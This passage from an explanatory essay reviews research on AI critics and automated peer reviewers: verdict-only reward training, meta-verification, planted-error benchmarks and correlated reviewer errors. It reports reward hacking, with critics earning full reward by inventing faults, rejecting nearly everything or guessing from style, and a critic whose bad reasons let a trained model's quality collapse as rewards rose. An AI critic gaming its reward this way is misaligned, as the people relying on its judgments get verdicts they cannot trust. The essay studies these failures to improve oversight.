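In that study, as in the others, the judge ruled on the answer and not on the reasoning. For a computer program, judging one is nearly the same as judging the other, since the program is the answer. Elasky and colleagues left mathematics out of their main experiments because a mathematical answer can be right even when the reasoning behind it is weak. In one trial debate, the proposer found the right maximum for a ratio by assuming, with only a loose justification, that a particular sequence of numbers was the best one. The critic accepted the assumption and checked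 the arithmetic. The debate was a success if judged by its final answer, but nobody had tested the assumption the answer depended on.

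## AI critics rewarded for reaching the expert's verdict

The debates that helped judges most had a critic who named a specific fault that the judge could check. Developers also train critics outside debates, to mark proofs, review code and supply the ratings that other models learn from. The cheapest way to train one is to collect work that experts have already judged, have the critic write a critique and a verdict, and reward it when its verdict matches the experts'. The critique is meant to be an argument for the verdict, but this method rewards the critic for a matching verdict however bad its reasons are. The training therefore rewards agreement without argument.

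### Full marks for an invented fault

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe running into this problem at the Chinese company DeepSeek. They wanted a model that could write rigorous proofs, so they needed another that could mark them. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model attempt them, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the attempts. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw 0. The critic read a problem and a proof, described any faults it found, and gave a score of its own. Apart from a check on the layout of its response, its reward was:

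reward = 1 − |critic's score − expert's score|

The vertical bars mean the size of the difference, whichever score is higher. The formula does not include the faults that the critic described.

As a made-up example, suppose the task is to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. The proof correctly rewrites the expression as (n − 1) × n × (n + 1) and notes that one of two neighbouring numbers must be even, so the product is divisible by 2. It then tries n = 1 to 10, finds that the product is divisible by 3 each time, and declares the result proved. The result is true, but ten examples don't establish it, and the expert gives the proof 0. Four critics might earn these rewards:

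| Critique | Score given | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Ten examples don't prove it for every n" | 0 | 1 |
| "The expression is rewritten incorrectly" (false) | 0 | 1 |
| "Ten examples don't prove it, but the gap is minor" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "No faults" | 1 | 0 |

The critic that invented a fault receives the same reward as the one that found the real fault, and twice as much as the one that found it but underrated it. A critic could therefore do well by learning what weak proofs tend to look like, or which problems the proof-writing model usually fails to solve, and then making up a plausible complaint. A critic that gave every proof 0.5 would always receive at least half the maximum reward. Shao and colleagues warned that their critic could receive the full reward while "hallucinating non-existent issues".

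### When people marked the critiques

Earlier AI critics learned from people who wrote or read critiques. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to imitate human critiques of short summaries. They also had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Reviewers found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. The reviewers don't seem to have accepted the model's suggestions blindly, because the people who had planted the flaws judged about the same share of the reviewers' critiques valid with help (71%) as without it (73%).

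On this task, the models were better at telling that a summary was flawed than at naming the flaw, and larger models did not close the gap. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise a writer's style and guess that this writer makes more mistakes than most. Its verdicts would then be better than chance even if it had found no specific fault. Rewarding the model only for its verdicts would strengthen this kind of guessing.

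In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic called CriticGPT to review code. They paid programmers to plant subtle bugs in code from ChatGPT, describe each bug, and rank several critiques of the altered code. CriticGPT learned from these rankings. It caught substantially more planted bugs than paid reviewers, who typically spent about fifty minutes on each piece of code, but it also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than the reviewers did. Critics that made more claims caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer.

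CriticGPT also reported problems in some ChatGPT answers that a human reviewer had rated "flawless". Other reviewers who saw its critiques of those answers agreed in 24% of cases that it had found a serious problem. Without critiques, second reviewers found a serious problem in "flawless" answers only 6% of the time. The critiques were therefore useful even though reviewers did not confirm about three-quarters of them, but only because people checked them.

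Having people read every critique is expensive, but one expert score for a proof is enough to reward any number of critiques of it. This is one reason to train on verdicts alone.

### Marking the critique as well as the proof

DeepSeek's solution was meta-verification, a second check on whether the faults a critic reports exist and justify its verdict. Shao and colleagues added it in four steps:

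1. They trained a first critic on verdicts alone, as above.
2. Mathematicians read its critiques and graded each one 0, 0.5 or 1.
3. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict those grades from the problem, the proof and the critique.
4. They trained the critic further, multiplying its reward for the verdict by the meta-verifier's grade for the critique.

The multiplication means a critic now needs both a good verdict and good reasons. In the example, the false complaint about rewriting the expression should get a grade of 0, which reduces that critic's reward from 1 to 0. The critic that named the real gap keeps its full reward.

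The average grade for critiques of proofs not used in training rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the critic's scores for the proofs were as accurate as before. Someone who measured only verdict accuracy would have concluded that the extra training achieved nothing. Verdict accuracy can't distinguish a critic that finds real faults from one that makes them up if both fail roughly the right proofs.

However, both the 0.85 and the 0.96 come from the meta-verifier, and the critic was trained to get high grades from it. Some of the improvement may come from critiques that get higher grades without being more accurate. New grades from mathematicians would be better evidence.

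The model that wrote the proofs had a related weakness. When it wrote and assessed a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore made 24% of the model's reward depend on its self-assessment. They again multiplied the accuracy of the assessment by the grade for its reasons. A worthless proof could now earn 0.24 if the model accurately described its faults, but nothing if the model falsely claimed success.

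### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Comparing critiques with experts' own notes gives a more independent measure. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 888 machine-written proofs in university mathematics. Experts had judged each proof and marked where the invalid ones went wrong. GPT-5.5, on its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs. When its reasons also had to agree with the experts', the figure fell to 55.1%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections had wrong or incomplete reasons. The average drop across the models was 12.3 percentage points.

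Kong and colleagues also trained the same starting model in two ways, rewarding either the verdict alone or the reasons as well. They tested both versions on verdicts:

| Training | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.1% | 48.4% | 1.6 |
| Verdict alone | 65.5% | 32.7% | 2.0 |
| Verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 27.9% | 2.4 |

Rewarding the critics for their reasons seems to have improved their verdicts too. But the test used only 94 proofs, so the last two rows differ by just a handful of proofs.

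Training on verdicts can also make a critic's reasons worse. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied critics that choose the better of two answers to a user's request. In one example, a user who froze during a presentation wants comfort. The critic correctly prefers the kinder answer, but its reason is that the answer has bullet points. On one test set, a 14-billion-parameter model gave wrong reasons for 40.0% of its correct choices. Training on verdicts alone raised that share to 46.9%, although accuracy also rose slightly, from 74.1% to 75.5%. Rewarding the critic only when both its choice and its reasons were right cut the share to 29.2%, with accuracy at 76.3%.

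A smaller model's reasons hardly changed under verdict-only training, so such training doesn't always make reasons worse. The improvement from rewarding reasons may also be partly stylistic, because the AI model Gemini 3 Pro prepared the reference reasons for both training and testing, here by combining human reviewers' comments, and also judged whether the critics' reasons matched them.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared critics' reasons with reasons that people had given and found much the same. In one case, a user wanted adverts of no more than 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the right set. o3 checked the limit and found that the other set broke it, while o3-mini, the smaller model, gave credit for a heading that read "Under 100 Characters" without checking the adverts' length. Training on verdicts alone lowered the critics'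 agreement with human reasons, while a reward that multiplied the verdict score by the reasons score raised it from 25% to 37%. The critics' other reasons were not necessarily bad, because a critic can give a sound reason that no human reviewer wrote down.

A critic's bad reasons matter most when another model learns from it. Lai and colleagues used two critics with nearly equal accuracy to train copies of the same model. The critic with worse reasons gave steadily higher rewards while the quality of the model's answers collapsed. With the other critic, the answers kept improving. The critics may have differed in other ways, but we would expect this result if a model can learn to add bullet points more quickly than it can learn to write kinder answers.

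### Faults that a computer can confirm

A critic can prove that a computer program is faulty by supplying an input that makes it fail. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a critic called Arbiter mainly to do this. When a program is faulty, Arbiter receives 0.05 out of a possible 1 for correctly rejecting it, another 0.15 for producing a test that runs and obeys the rules of the problem, another 0.75 if that test makes the program fail, and the last 0.05 for naming the type of failure.

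Deng and colleagues also tried rewarding the verdict alone. Since 85% of the programs in training were faulty, the critic could do well by rejecting nearly everything. Its reward rose, but its accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed between 56% and 58%. Its use of tools to run programs and try out tests fell from almost five times per program to less than once.

Verdicts can even point in the wrong direction. Deng and colleagues tested the model behind Arbiter on 1,046 programs with hidden faults, all of which had passed their original tests:

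| Version | Programs rejected | Programs broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without tools | 87.6% | 10.9% |
| With tools | 67.4% | 31.5% |
| With tools and training | 83.4% | 50.7% |

All the programs were faulty, so a critic could get a perfect score for its verdicts by rejecting every one without reading it. With tools, the model's verdicts got worse, but it became almost three times as good at demonstrating faults.

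Other papers from 2026 differ in how much of a critic's output they check. *SWE-Critix* (2026) rewards only the verdict, with +1 if it matches the test results and −1 otherwise. *ExecuCritic* (2026) also trains its critic to name the type of failure that occurred when the program ran. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) rewards a correct verdict on each step of an AI agent's work, which makes it harder to succeed by guessing but doesn't test the critic's reasons. In *EnGRICH* (2026), a checker compares a critique with a fixed list of points and marks each as matched, missing or incorrect.

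### Who checks the second checker?

Most research arguments can't be checked by running them as code, so another reader has to check a critic's reasons, and that reader may also agree without checking. DeepSeek's meta-verifier could have this problem. It was trained with the same kind of reward as the first critic, based on how close its grade was to the expert's. It could therefore get the full reward by giving a bad critique the right low grade and inventing the critique's faults. It might also approve a critique because it too rated the proof poorly. The same objection would apply to a third model added to check the second.

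The usual reply is that confirming a named fault is easier than finding one. A reader has to consider every step to find the gap in the proof about n³ − n, but can test the false complaint about rewriting the expression just by multiplying the three factors together. The definition of a critique in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) requires a "witness", such as a counterexample or a failing test, that lets a checker assess the claim with limited resources. The chain of checkers can then end with something that a computer can run or a person can work out by hand.

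Kong and colleagues found that the model gpt-oss-120b, acting as a critic, accepted 61% of invalid proofs. When grading other models' critiques, the same model agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time, but it had the experts' notes on each proof, which DeepSeek's meta-verifier did not. This shows that a weak critic can check a critique against experts' notes, which is easier than confirming a fault without them.

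In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) had graduates answer 64 multiple-choice questions from school mathematics exams without an answer key. Those who worked alone were right 66% of the time, those who first saw two other people's solutions 83%, and those who also saw two critiques of those solutions 91%. Seeing more of other people's work would help anyone, so a fairer comparison is with a majority vote among several first-level critics, which takes about the same total effort. That vote was right 87% of the time, so the extra level of checking added two or three correct answers. On an English reading test it added almost nothing (60.9% against 60.8%). Wen and colleagues also found that AI models had notable difficulty critiquing critiques. The reply to the regress is therefore convincing when a critic supplies a witness,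 but much less so when it supplies only an opinion.

### When the critic finds nothing

A critic that reports no faults gives the second checker, the meta-verifier, little to confirm. This matters in the procedure that Shao and colleagues used to label new proofs automatically. The critic wrote many independent critiques of each proof. The meta-verifier then ran several checks on each critique that reported a fault, and the critique counted only if most of those checks confirmed it. The proof's lowest score became its label if enough confirmed critiques gave that score. If the critiques produced no confirmed fault, the proof got a 1. Shao and colleagues sent unclear cases to mathematicians or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human marking completely.

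A label of 0 or 0.5 thus depends on somebody naming a fault and others confirming it, while a label of 1 depends on nobody finding one. Failing to find a fault can still be good evidence that there isn't one. If each critique has a 10% chance of catching a subtle fault, independently of the others, the chance that 64 critiques all miss it is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. But if the critic can't detect the fault, 64 critiques give no more evidence of its absence than one does.

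DeepSeek did use 64 critiques per proof when it attempted competition problems. Mathematicians then marked its best proofs and found complete solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, so passing all 64 critiques was evidently some evidence that a proof was correct. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) offers further evidence that repeated checks help. A majority vote of 16 checks on each step of a solution agreed with human markers on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check. Training on those votes worked slightly better than training on checks made with the correct answer in view. The paper's explanation amounts to answer confirmation bias, though it doesn't use that term.

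Rewarding critics for their reasons doesn't solve the problem of acceptance without reasons. In Kong and colleagues' test, checking the reasons greatly reduced the models' scores on invalid proofs, but on valid proofs it changed the scores of ten of the 11 models by no more than 0.2 points. Arbiter's training has the same gap, since it gives the full reward for correctly accepting a program without requiring evidence. Deng and colleagues added a penalty for accepting faulty programs. On their harder problems, this raised the share of accepted programs that were correct from 77.8% to 81.0%, and the likelihood ratio of an acceptance from about 7 to 8.5. But the critic also accepted fewer of the correct programs, 62.9% instead of 76.7%.

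When a critic accepts a proof, DeepSeek's instructions require it to explain why the key steps, or the ones it doubted, are correct. A second checker could examine those explanations, although a critic can write that a step clearly follows without having tested it. The labelling procedure sends only critiques that report faults to the meta-verifier, so it doesn't check the explanations given for accepted proofs.

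## AI reviews of research papers with planted faults

Developers of AI systems that review whole research papers often test them by comparing the systems' scores with those of human reviewers. One example is paperreview.ai, a free tool that reads a paper, looks up related work and writes a review. In *Tech Overview*, Jiang and Ng describe testing it on papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine learning conference that publishes its reviews. The tool rated each paper on seven qualities, such as originality and the soundness of the experiments. Jiang and Ng used 150 papers to find the weighting of these ratings that best predicted human scores, then tested that weighting on another 147.

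The AI's scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 with one human reviewer's scores, compared with 0.41 between two human reviewers. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. Jiang and Ng took this as a sign that the tool was "approaching human-level performance".

These figures can't show that either the AI or the humans checked the papers' arguments. Two reviewers will agree if both read only the abstract and like the same results, or if both are easily impressed by clear writing. Because Jiang and Ng fitted the AI's scores to human ones, the scores will reflect whatever the humans responded to, good or bad. If most human reviewers overlook a fault, an AI that finds it and marks the paper down will agree with them less than an AI that overlooks it too.

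Human reviewers also agree with each other so little that matching them isn't very hard. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) compared AI and human scores for 984 papers from a computational linguistics conference. The correlation between human reviewers was 0.31, and the best model, GPT-5.4, reached 0.28 with the most favourable of five prompts. But every model's scores were further from the human scores, on average, than a constant guess of 2.5 on the five-point scale.

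People's ratings of reviews can also be unreliable. In slides for *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025), a session at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, the computer scientist Nihar Shah describes an experiment that added useless text to human reviews, such as a copy of the paper's abstract. Other researchers rated the padded reviews 4.29 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.73 for the originals.

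### Similar scores, different error rates

A more direct test is to put known errors into papers and count how many the reviewer finds. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, compared the two approaches. First they paired papers that the research community had received well with papers it had received badly, as measured by citations, awards and review scores, and checked how often AI reviewers made more comments on the badly received one. Then they planted errors in other papers, from fields including econometrics and genomics. The table shows the version of each system that did best on the first test.

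| AI reviewer | Commented more on the weaker paper | Planted errors found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 83% | 71.6% |
| Single prompt to DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80% | 31.0% |
| Reviewer3 (commercial) | 80% | 26.5% |
| 'coarse with Grok-4.1-Fast | 66% | 12.8% |

The first three systems were about equally good at telling weak papers from strong ones, but one of them found more than twice as many planted errors as the other two. Nguyen and colleagues, whose group made OpenAIReview, point out that Reviewer3 and 'coarse report only a few high-priority comments per paper, so they may have detected errors that they left out. Even so, the figures in the middle column don't show how much the top three differed at finding errors.

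Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested paperreview.ai on 15 astrophysics papers with 177 planted errors. It found 40.7% of them. Jiang and Ng had warned that the tool might be less accurate outside fields like AI, so it might do better on machine learning papers.

### Breaking the links in a paper

Nils Dycke and Iryna Gurevych designed a test that focuses on a paper's reasoning. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, divide a paper into four levels:

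- the method, which is how the researchers ran the experiment
- the results it produced
- the conclusions they drew from those results
- the findings, which are what the paper claims to contribute to knowledge

A finding is sound only if every conclusion behind it is sound and the conclusions together are enough to establish it. Conclusions depend on results in the same way. A result is sound if the method follows good scientific practice and could plausibly have produced it. Judging a method takes outside knowledge, but a reader can mostly use the paper alone to check whether the results support the conclusions and the conclusions support the findings.

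Dycke and Gurevych had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, break these links in accepted papers from AI and language-processing conferences. It made three kinds of edit:

- A finding edit makes the finding claim more than the conclusions support, for instance by turning a correlation into a cause. One paper said that its speech model outperformed text-only models and earlier speech methods. The edited version said that it outperformed "all existing models".
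- A conclusion edit adds a claim that no experiment supports. A paper reporting a 5% gain in accuracy on maths problems now also claimed a gain of 7% that its authors had never measured.
- A result edit changes the evidence so that it no longer supports the conclusion. In a paper on whether ChatGPT can assess people's personalities, a consistency score of 0.907 became 0.807.

Dycke and Gurevych edited 133 papers to make 391 versions with broken logic. They also made 540 versions with harmless edits, because an AI reviewer may write a different review after any change to the text. These edits switched between American and British spelling or between active and passive sentences, added small language mistakes, or changed the layout.

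Dycke and Gurevych then had AI systems review the original and edited papers. Some systems were general-purpose models prompted to write a review, one was a team of AI agents, and two were models that other researchers had trained on human reviews. For each edited paper, they measured how the review differed from the review of the original in the number of topics about the research logic, the share of positive statements, and the overall score. A good reviewer should become more critical when an edit breaks the logic, and stay much the same when it changes only the spelling.

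No system's reviews changed significantly more for broken logic than for harmless edits on any of the three measures. Dycke and Gurevych also divided the difference between the two edits' effects by the normal variation in a system's reviews after harmless edits. Averaged over the three measures, the result was 0.13 for the most responsive system and 0.02 for the least.

To check that the test could detect a good reviewer, the researchers simulated one. For each edited version of a paper, they paraphrased GPT-4o-mini's review of the original. If the edit had broken the logic, they also added a comment on the fault and lowered the score. These reviews did change significantly on all three measures, and the difference was 1.70 times the normal variation.

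### What the unchanged reviews show

The simulated reviewer was an easy case for the test to detect. It commented on every broken link, and its other reviews were paraphrases of the same text, so they probably varied much less than real ones. The real systems wrote a new review each time. When a paper received a harmless edit, only 27% to 57% of the statements in the reviews from before and after the edit appeared in both, depending on the system. With that much random variation, the test could have missed a system that reacted to, say, one broken link in five.

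The three measures are also indirect, because none records whether the review mentioned the planted fault. A review with a new complaint about the fault in place of an old one about the experiments could score exactly the same. Dycke and Gurevych chose this approach because a review can't mention everything, and a serious fault should still make reviews more critical on average. That is reasonable, but their conclusion that AI reviewers "clearly lack this skill" is too strong for such indirect evidence.

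Three postgraduate researchers checked 92 edited papers and judged that 90.2% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, though they often disagreed about this. The edits they judged harmless can't explain the result, since a reviewer that reacted to every real fault would still have reacted to nine edits in ten. But some of the real faults may have seemed too small to mention. For example, a referee who reads that a model beats "all existing models" may assume that the authors are exaggerating a little.

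The experiment supports the conclusion that the tone, score and emphasis of these systems' reviews were little or no guide to whether the paper's logic was intact. If the systems gave about the same verdict either way, the likelihood ratio of a favourable review was close to 1, at least for this kind of fault, which is a good reason not to treat such a review as a check on the reasoning.

The experiment doesn't show why the reviews stayed the same. Agreement without argument could explain it, but so could inattention or missing text, since Dycke and Gurevych shortened papers that were too long for a model to use well. To separate these explanations, the experiment would have had to vary how believable the conclusions were, as well as whether the logic was sound.

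The finding and conclusion edits are particularly hard to interpret because they change what the paper claims. A reviewer who cared only about the conclusion might object to the bolder claim without checking the evidence for it. Result edits are closer to the syllogism experiments because they weaken the evidence without changing the conclusion, but the main comparison combined all three kinds of edit.

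### Newer models find more

The systems that Dycke and Gurevych tested used models that are now old, such as GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 2. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) tested later models on 713 machine learning papers with a planted error that undermined a central claim. They also made the job easier by asking each model for a ranked list of passages likely to contain an error, instead of the general review that Dycke and Gurevych had asked for. They did this because an earlier experiment had found GPT-4 better at spotting errors when asked specifically to look for them. The best model, GPT 5, included the right passage in its top ten 39.1% of the time.

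By 2026 the best systems were finding most planted errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Zubeldia and colleagues added 15 machine learning papers to their astrophysics papers, and included their own AI reviewer, Skepthical, in the comparison. The table gives the best and worst results in each test.

| Test | Papers | Most errors found | Fewest errors found |
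| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xi and colleagues | Machine learning | 39% (GPT 5) | 20% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Eight fields | 72% (OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5) | 12% ('coarse with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) |
| Litvak | Psychology | 71% (GPT-5.5) | 30% (Reviewer3) |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Astrophysics | 71% (Skepthical) | 1% (OpenReviewer-8B) |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Machine learning | 81% (GPT-5.5) | 2% (OpenReviewer-8B) |

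OpenReviewer-8B, the worst performer in the last two rows, is a small model trained on about 79,000 human reviews. It apparently learned to write reviews without learning to find errors.

Zubeldia and colleagues asked a newer model, GPT-5.5, for a referee report in a single sentence, without telling it to look for errors. It found 60.5% of the planted errors in astrophysics and 63.9% in machine learning. Given the same prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9% and 11.1%. Some AI reviewers now find many of the faults in research papers, though others still miss most of them.

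These tests differ from Dycke and Gurevych's because many of the errors were wrong numbers, faulty equations or misquoted sources rather than broken reasoning. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, the best system found 83% of false claims and 70% of errors in reasoning. But every system's rate on reasoning errors was a multiple of 10%, which suggests that the test included only about ten such errors.

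AI models also planted most of the errors and decided whether each review had found them, so the tests may favour the kinds of mistake that models notice easily. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged 33 valid. Litvak spot-checked some of the 100 errors.

Some systems find more errors partly because they make more criticisms. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made about 50 comments on each paper and found roughly seven of its ten planted errors, but nobody checked how many of the other comments were right. Zubeldia and colleagues checked for false alarms by having the systems review clean copies of the papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the criticisms were clearly false. Criticisms of mathematics were false much more often, 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

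Together, the systems in Litvak's test caught 93 of the 100 errors. The seven they all missed were omissions. For example, Litvak had removed the preregistration details from one paper, along with a statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. A reviewer who reads every sentence carefully will still miss an omission unless they know what a good paper would contain.

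### Whether the model looked

Zubeldia and colleagues also found evidence that models miss many errors because they don't check for them. They ran Claude Code, an AI agent that can read files and run programs, with the same model and tools but two sets of instructions. One was the single sentence asking for a referee report, and the other explained at length what to check and how. The agent found 28.8% of the astrophysics errors with the short instructions and 61.0% with the long ones. It only read the paper and replied when given the short instructions, but it wrote 21 programs to check calculations across the set of papers when given the long ones.

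Even with the long instructions, the agent never opened any of the cited papers, although it had access to them. To find citation errors, it may therefore have relied on what the model had learned in training. It found 27% of these errors in astrophysics and 60% in machine learning, while Skepthical, which has to read each cited paper, found 47% and 53%. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that models have learned the machine learning literature better, so they can often spot a false citation from memory.

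Dycke and Gurevych had raised a similar concern about earlier tests. A model that spots a mistake in a famous formula may have recalled the formula instead of following the argument. A reviewer that works from memory will notice false statements that contradict what it has learned and accept those that fit, without checking the argument. A high detection rate can therefore overstate how well a model checks arguments, especially in a familiar field.

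### Flaws that models notice and excuse

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can judge an experiment before anyone has run it. The researchers took experiment designs from well-regarded machine learning papers and had an AI model add one flaw to each, typically by changing about 2% of the text. A flawed design might give one method extra tuning, or let it use the answers it was supposed to predict. The models saw both designs and had to pick the sounder one. A model got credit for a pair only if it chose correctly with the designs in either order, so random guessing would score 25%. The benchmark has 1,858 pairs and excludes any that a panel of models found easy.

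The strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, scored about 78% to 79%. Graduate-level reviewers checked a sample of the pairs, and the results suggest that about 14% of the pairs are ambiguous or invalid, which may account for some of the models' errors.

When models chose the flawed design, they had often noticed the flaw but decided it didn't matter, perhaps because it was standard practice in the field. Other models preferred a flawed design because it described its procedure in more detail. One model objected to leaving failed cases out of a success rate when it read the sound design first, but praised the same choice when it read the flawed design first. A written explanation does not guarantee that a model has weighed the flaw sensibly, as was also the case with the AI markers that excused gaps in school mathematics.

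Belief in the conclusion is unlikely to explain these mistakes. The designs have no results yet, and both designs in a pair test the same idea, so a bias towards the idea would not favour the flawed one. Some models' answers did include incorrect recollections of the original paper, but that is a different kind of mistake. The experiment therefore shows that models can approve bad methods even when there is no preferred result to support.

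A reviewer normally sees only one version of a paper. Ebadian and colleagues imitated this by having models score each design separately from 0 to 100. The best model, Opus 5, gave the sound design the higher score in 68.8% of pairs, counting ties as half, where guessing would give 50%. Unlike the scores in Dycke and Gurevych's experiment, its scores did respond to flaws, but a model scoring designs this way would often rate a flawed one above its sound counterpart.

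### Human reviewers miss most planted errors too

Human referees are not a very demanding standard for judging how well AI finds planted faults. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer-Review of Blinding Reviewers*, Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. Those who replied mentioned an average of two. The researchers mainly wanted to test whether hiding the authors' names or making reviewers sign their reports would improve reviews, and neither helped reviewers find more weaknesses.

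Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, report a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, another medical journal. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, three papers each contained nine major and five minor planted errors, and between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, or about 30%. A review of ten studies by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, concludes that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

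The best AI systems of 2026 found a larger share of planted errors than these reviewers did, but the comparison is not fair. The papers and errors were different, and a human referee who finds one fatal fault may recommend rejection without listing the others. An AI reviewer that makes 50 comments has many more chances to mention a planted error.

Shah's NeurIPS slides describe an experiment that made a fairer comparison by giving people and AI the same errors. The researchers wrote a paper and made three faulty versions, each with a major error in one of its main claimed contributions. The ordinary review process at a leading machine learning conference between 2022 and 2024 produced 79 reviews. GPT-4 consistently found one of the errors, sometimes found another when the researchers steered it towards that error, and never found the third. Shah warns that the results may not generalise,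 since they all come from versions of a single paper.

Xi and colleagues cite controlled studies in which expert reviewers missed major errors and still recommended acceptance. These failures are as hard to interpret as those of the AI reviewers. The orthopaedic trial was more informative because it planted the same errors in two versions of a paper, one with a positive result and one with a null result. None of these AI tests did this.

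## Agreement among reviewers who share the same beliefs

Research teams often ask several reviewers to read a draft, hoping that each will catch what the others miss. They then treat unanimous approval as much stronger evidence than approval from one reviewer. That is reasonable if the reviewers make different mistakes. But if they all already accept the conclusion, and therefore check the argument less carefully, their unanimous approval may be only slightly stronger evidence than one reviewer's.

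### Condorcet's assumption

The standard argument for asking several people is the Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when a question has two possible answers, each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and the voters make their mistakes independently. A majority vote then becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority vote among five is right 84% of the time, and one among 25 is right 98% of the time.

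Voters are independent if one voter's verdict gives no clue to another's for someone who already knows the right answer. But shared evidence, concepts or methods can lead people to the same mistakes even if they never influence one another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, imagine an observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and sees the first ten jurors vote "not guilty". The observer should expect the eleventh to do the same, because the evidence in court is probably misleading. Dietrich and List proved that such a jury, however large, can't be more reliable than the evidence its members share.

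A shared prior belief has a similar effect. In the syllogism experiments, students accepted 71% of the invalid arguments that had believable conclusions. If each student independently had a 71% chance of accepting such an argument, the majority of a group of five would accept it 85% of the time, and the majority of a group of 25 about 99% of the time. The theorem then works in reverse, and adding voters makes the mistake more likely. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the general result that the majority of a very large committee is wrong in exactly the share of cases where something the members have in common makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right.

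### The effective number of reviewers

Statisticians measure how far two reviewers' mistakes coincide with a correlation, r. It is 1 if they always go wrong on the same papers and 0 if one reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the other's. The average r across all pairs in a group of n reviewers gives the effective number of reviewers:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five reviewers with an average correlation of 0.6 count as 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5, independent reviewers. Even a hundred such reviewers would count as fewer than 1.7, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ r, where r is the average correlation.

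The formula comes from the variance of the group's average vote, which measures how much the average would vary by chance. If each reviewer is right with probability p, the variance for n independent reviewers is p(1 − p) ÷ n. According to *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (n − 1)r. The effective number is how many independent reviewers would produce the same variance. This assumes that the reviewers are equally accurate and that every pair has roughly the same correlation, r.

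The formula does not give the probability that a majority is right, or that a paper with five endorsements is sound, because those probabilities depend on how the reviewers' mistakes coincide. Suppose each of five reviewers endorses 80% of good arguments and 20% of flawed ones. In 60% of cases, what they have in common leads all five to the same verdict, and in the other 40% they judge independently, so r is 0.6. All five will endorse about 61% of good arguments and 12% of flawed ones. If half the arguments are good, a unanimous yes raises the chance that an argument is good from 50% to 84%. A yes from one reviewer would have raised it to 80%, and a unanimous yes from five independent reviewers to 99.9%.

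### How often AI models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard. Each question had three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

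Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. But agreement was greater between more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for shared developers. On Helm, sharing a developer added only about two percentage points.

Kim and colleagues also used some models to mark the others, counting an answer as right if it matched the marker's own. The markers overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked an answer right whenever both models had made the same mistake. They underrated more accurate models, whose right answers they sometimes marked wrong.

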